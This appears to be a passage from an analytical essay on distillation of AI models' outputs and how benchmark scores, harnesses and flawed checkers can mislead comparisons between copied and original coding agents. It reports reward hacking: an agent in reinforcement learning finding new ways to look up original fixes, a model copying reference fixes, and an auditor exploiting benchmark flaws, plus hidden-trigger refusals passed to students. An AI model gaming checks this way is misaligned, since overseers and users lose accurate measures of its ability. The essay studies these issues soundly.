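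Countermeasures could provide better evidence, because they change the supply of outputs while much else stays the same. Providers now look for unusual patterns of use, check some customers' identities, limit how much of a model's reasoning they show, and share their findings with each other. The US agencies also recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. This could harm honest customers suspected by mistake, and the harm might be hard to notice in a long coding run. If such measures work, they should slow down a laboratory that depends heavily on copied outputs but hardly affect one that only supplements its own data with them.

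There are some signs of a slowdown. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.ai had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One of them attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. GSMinfo reports that Moonshot turned to models from Google and Meta as outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic became harder to obtain, which suggests that Moonshot considered such data useful.

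These reports are the most direct evidence so far that copied outputs affect what Chinese laboratories can build, but they rest on anonymous sources, and the delay had other causes. A US rule that took effect on 19 November also restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad, which could push GLM-5.5 into 2027. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, the same week Reuters reported the delay, and says its new design lets it match models three or four times its size. The sources didn't specify which of GLM-5.5's abilities were delayed for lack of outside data, so the delay may have had little to do with coding, computer use or other agentic skills.

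## What benchmark scores show about a copied agent

Suppose two agents each solve 75% of the tasks in the same coding test. Agent A learned mainly from another model's trajectories, and agent B mainly through reinforcement learning. Their scores show that they can solve the same share of these tasks with this harness and these tools, but not how either agent learned to do so or how it would do on work that differs from the test.

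### Two agents with the same score

Further tests could separate the two. The results in this table are invented, and each is a percentage of tasks.

| Test | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| The original test | 75 | 75 |
| The same tasks in another harness | 58 | 70 |
| The same tasks with unfamiliar tools | 54 | 69 |
| Tasks three times as long | 30 | 42 |
| The original tasks, with an error planted partway through | 45 | 63 |
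| Four successes in four attempts at an original task | 70 | 48 |

A tester could plant an error by starting the agent from a run that has already gone wrong, such as one in which somebody has edited the wrong file. A still solves 60% (45/75) of the tasks it could otherwise solve, and B still solves 84% (63/75). The theory of imitation predicts a difference in this direction if A's training runs contained few such mistakes.

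Both agents solve 75% of the original tasks. If a task three times as long is like three of those tasks in a row, each agent should solve about 0.75³, or 42%, of the longer tasks. B does, but A solves only 30%, which suggests that its errors build up.

A looks better on repeated runs. If A had the same 75% chance of solving every task, it would solve only 32% of them on all four runs (0.75⁴), so its score of 70% means that it solves nearly the same tasks every time. A customer would value that reliability, but it could also mean that those tasks closely resemble A's training data. The tester could check by writing new tasks of the same kind and difficulty. If A does much worse on them and B doesn't, the more likely explanation is that the original tasks resembled A's training data.

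Even these results wouldn't prove that A is a copy. An original agent trained in one harness with one set of tools could produce A's results, and an agent copied from a teacher recorded in ten harnesses could produce B's. The tests measure how well a skill generalizes. Evidence of its origin has to come from training records or from tool-use habits the agent shares with its suspected teacher. Nobody seems to have published results from the full set of tests for a matched pair of agents, though researchers have studied most of the tests separately.

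### Benchmark knowledge that passes through a teacher

If a copier has the teacher work on the benchmark's own tasks, or on others from the same repositories, the student trains on something close to the answers. SWE-smith avoided this by leaving out SWE-bench's repositories. Less obviously, answers can also reach the student through a teacher that trained on the test.

Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, trained teacher models on the test questions of GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and then distilled them into student models using medical exam questions. A tiny two-layer student scored 73.9% on GPQA, close to the 77.3% scored by OpenAI's o1, although it wasn't trained on the test questions. Without such a teacher, the same kind of model scored 25.8%, about the same as guessing. The researchers warn that developers who don't know what their teacher model was trained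 on can inflate their scores this way by accident. However, the students in this study learned from the teacher's probabilities, which customers of closed models generally don't receive.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) also tested students trained only on a teacher's text. One small Qwen student was trained on the outputs of a teacher fine-tuned on GPQA, and another on the outputs of a teacher without that fine-tuning. When the teachers answered general requests unrelated to GPQA, the first student scored 31.3% and the second 26.3%. When the teachers wrote only sequences of numbers, the students scored 29.8% and 28.3%, a difference of about three questions out of 198.

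The effect on text-trained students is therefore real but modest, and it may be even weaker when the copier's model is from a different family than the teacher. All the students in this study were from their teachers' families, and in earlier research, traits passed through number sequences only when teacher and student shared a base model. The tests were multiple-choice, so the size of the effect on agents is unknown.

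The same researchers trained teachers to refuse requests containing a hidden trigger. Students trained on text refused at most 3% of triggered requests, while one student trained on the teacher's probabilities refused 85.5%. A memorized fix for one Django bug seems more like the triggered refusal than like general exam knowledge, because it appears only when that bug comes up. If so, a copier would pick it up mainly from runs on that task or a very similar one, and could avoid most such fixes by avoiding the benchmark's repositories.

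Training can also be too narrow even when it contains no benchmark answers. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested SWE-smith's student, SWE-agent-LM-32B, on a different task, writing single methods (small named pieces of a program). The student beat the model it started from when both worked inside the SWE-agent harness. Without a harness, it scored 66.6, no better than that model. Inside the harness, it scored 39.6 with a limit of ten steps and needed a limit of 75 to reach 63.5. Its 33-point gain in repairing faults therefore seems to include a good deal of skill at using SWE-agent, which is useful but narrower than the score suggests.

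### What the harness adds to a score

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. On one day in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in the standard harness and 99.9% in another. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. The second harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other.

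TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum effort. Keeping its earlier work therefore helped far more than additional thinking. Many reports, including one of TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard harness. The fair comparison uses Astra's score in that same harness, 62.7%, which is still a large improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July that Sol also did far better when the harness kept its reasoning and condensed its history.

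Differences between harnesses can make a copied agent look closer to its teacher in ability, or further from it, than it is. If the teacher runs in its developer's own harness and the student runs in a plain public one, the gap between their scores partly reflects the harnesses. A copier who tunes a harness to the student can make the gap look smaller than it is.

Changing the harness can reverse the ranking of two models. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, gives Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores for several models in two versions of one harness that differed in tool-call format. GLM-4.7 led Kimi K2.5 by 44.9% to 38.8% in the first version but trailed it by 37.1% to 49.4% in the second. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so chance may explain part of the swing. On SWE-bench Verified, the scores of five of the seven models varied by less than five points across three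 harnesses.

### Moving a trained agent to another harness

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested fine-tuned coding agents outside the harness they were trained in. Two of the models they tested, SWE-Lego and Nebius, were trained on runs recorded in OpenHands. The table shows SWE-bench Verified scores for these two and the Qwen models they started from. The last harness in the table, mini-swe-agent, is about 100 lines of code and offers only a shell.

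| Harness | Qwen3-32B | Trained as SWE-Lego | Qwen3-30B | Trained as Nebius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 29.0% | 52.6% | 25.2% | 49.7% |
| Claude Code | 23.2% | 44.2% | 26.8% | 46.0% |
| OpenCode | 18.4% | 8.4% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| mini-swe-agent | 8.0% | 37.6% | 14.0% | 20.4% |

Nebius scored 29 points lower in mini-swe-agent than in OpenHands. Its advantage over the untrained model shrank from 24.5 points in OpenHands to 19.2 in Claude Code, 8.2 in OpenCode and 6.4 in mini-swe-agent, which is only about a quarter of its advantage in OpenHands. SWE-Lego's score collapsed in OpenCode because OpenCode couldn't read most of its tool calls. A tool-call converter might fix that without further training.

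Thangarajah and colleagues attribute these drops to fine-tuning because the untrained models' scores varied by fewer points across harnesses. But the untrained Qwen3-32B lost 72% of its score between OpenHands and mini-swe-agent, a larger proportion than either trained model lost. SWE-Lego also gained more over its starting model in mini-swe-agent (29.6 points) than in OpenHands (23.6). Some of the drop must therefore come from the bare harness being harder for models of this size. The trained models' OpenHands scores also come from other published reports, so the settings may differ.

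The researchers' own training experiment gives a cleaner comparison because they ran every test themselves. They fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on 576 successful runs by GLM-4.7 in Claude Code. Its score rose by 10.0 points in Claude Code, 1.6 in OpenCode and 3.8 in mini-swe-agent. They take the gains in OpenCode and mini-swe-agent as evidence of a planning skill that transfers. That may be right, but most of the improvement did not carry over, and 1.6 points is only eight tasks out of 500.

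The Qwen team likewise found that training on runs recorded in one harness helped little in others. Training on more tool-call formats raised SWE-bench Verified scores even with the same amount of data, so a copier would benefit from recording a teacher in several harnesses. But Nex-N1, another model in the *DCAS* tests, had learned from runs in many formats and still scored 50.8% in Claude Code and only 15.6% in mini-swe-agent.

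Strong models from well-known developers also handle some tool-call formats much worse than others. In the Qwen team's internal test of five formats, GLM-4.7's rate of following the format ranged from 0% to 100%, and GPT-5.2's from 14% to 84%. A sharp drop in a model's score in a new harness is therefore weak evidence that it learned by copying.

Unfamiliar tools may reveal a different weakness in a copied agent. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) tested agents on obscure languages such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. Written strategies from Claude Opus 4.6's run didn't help weaker agents, but a small library of helper code did. The weaker agents could apparently understand the strategies but couldn't write the code needed to carry them out. They had only read the strategies and had not trained on the runs, but a student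 that did train on them could plausibly have the same problem.

### Runs that the checker judges wrongly

An agent can also earn a benchmark score without solving the tasks. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automatic auditor that searches agent benchmarks for ways to do this. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks covering software, websites, desktops and command lines, and got nearly perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving any tasks. Repeated repairs to four of the benchmarks reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly all to less than 10%.

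The audit shows what a program designed to cheat can do, but gives little evidence of how often ordinary agents cheat. Wang and colleagues do cite a real case. IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the original fixes.

Agent B's reinforcement learning may make this problem worse. The Qwen team reports that as its agent improved during this kind of training, it found new ways to look up the original repairs after the researchers had removed the obvious ones, and they had to block the new ones too. Agent A may have learned the same tricks from a teacher's passing runs. The 75% could therefore be too high for either agent.

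Some environments report success for actions that had no effect. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes MedAgentBench, which simulates a hospital's electronic records. When an agent tries to change a record, the harness checks only the form of the request and reports success without changing the record. An agent that rereads the record to confirm its change won't find it. A student trained on such runs could learn that checking is pointless or confusing. The audit also examined 25 tools in another benchmark, AgentDojo, and found that at least five didn't behave as described.

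Checkers also mark successful runs as failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* reports an audit of 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures, of which 15.3% were marked wrongly. The error rate ranged from zero in WorkArena, a test of office workflows with 24 runs in the audit, to 21.7% in WebArena. If the overall rate applied to our coding test, about 3.8 percentage points of each agent's 25% failure rate would be successes. The audit didn't look at passing runs, so it doesn't provide a rate for false successes. If one pass in ten were false, each agent's score would fall by 7.5 points.

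These errors may affect some agents more than others, which would distort comparisons between them. A student trained on runs that passed a flawed check learns the kinds of solution that the check accepts. It may then score higher on that benchmark than an equally capable agent whose correct solutions take a form the check rejects.

### What the open-weight lag shows

Benchmark scores are also the basis for a broader argument that open-weight models follow closed ones so closely because their developers copy the closed models. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January. That lag corresponds to 8 points on Epoch's capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months.

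The lag seems longer for cyber tasks, which test skills such as finding and exploiting security holes. The UK AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months in July. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model.

The number of months by which followers lag the leaders depends on how fast the leaders improve as well as on the followers' ability. A gap of 8 points is a four-month lag if the leaders gain two points a month, and an eight-month lag if they gain one. When the leaders are improving quickly, a short lag can therefore mean a sizeable gap in ability.

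Copying would produce a short lag, because a follower could start collecting runs as soon as a new closed model came out and finish training a few months later. Published methods would also produce a short lag, because a laboratory can read how others trained their agents, download a harness and tens of thousands of tasks, and train its own model. Laboratories with similar staff, hardware and ideas might also reach the same point independently a few months apart. The gap between release dates may also differ from the gap between when the models were finished, because a company can hold back a finished model for months.

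"Open-weight" doesn't mean "copied." The category includes models from developers nobody has accused of copying, while Alibaba, which Anthropic has accused, keeps its Qwen3-Max closed.

The longer lag on cyber tasks fits copying fairly well, because closed models refuse many cyber requests, which leaves fewer runs to copy. It also fits the other explanations, since companies may publish less about offensive security and open-weight developers may spend less on it. Part of the difference may also come from measurement, because the cyber estimates use different tests from the general index.

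The measured gap between two models can also depend on the harness. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde, 2026) tested models on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The closed Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the open-weight Kimi K2.5 by 13 points when both answered in a single pass without tools, and by 21 points when both worked as agents in a basic harness. In that harness, 39% of Kimi's runs crashed, compared with 9% of Gemini's. Clearer instructions cut Kimi's crashes to 25% of runs but raised its success rate only from 21.7% to 25.0%, so crashes explain only part of the gap.

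Repeating the comparison with the tests in the first table would be more informative. If open-weight models matched closed ones on familiar benchmarks but fell well behind on planted errors, unfamiliar tools and longer tasks, that would suggest narrow training. It still wouldn't show whose outputs, if anyone's, the open-weight models had trained on.
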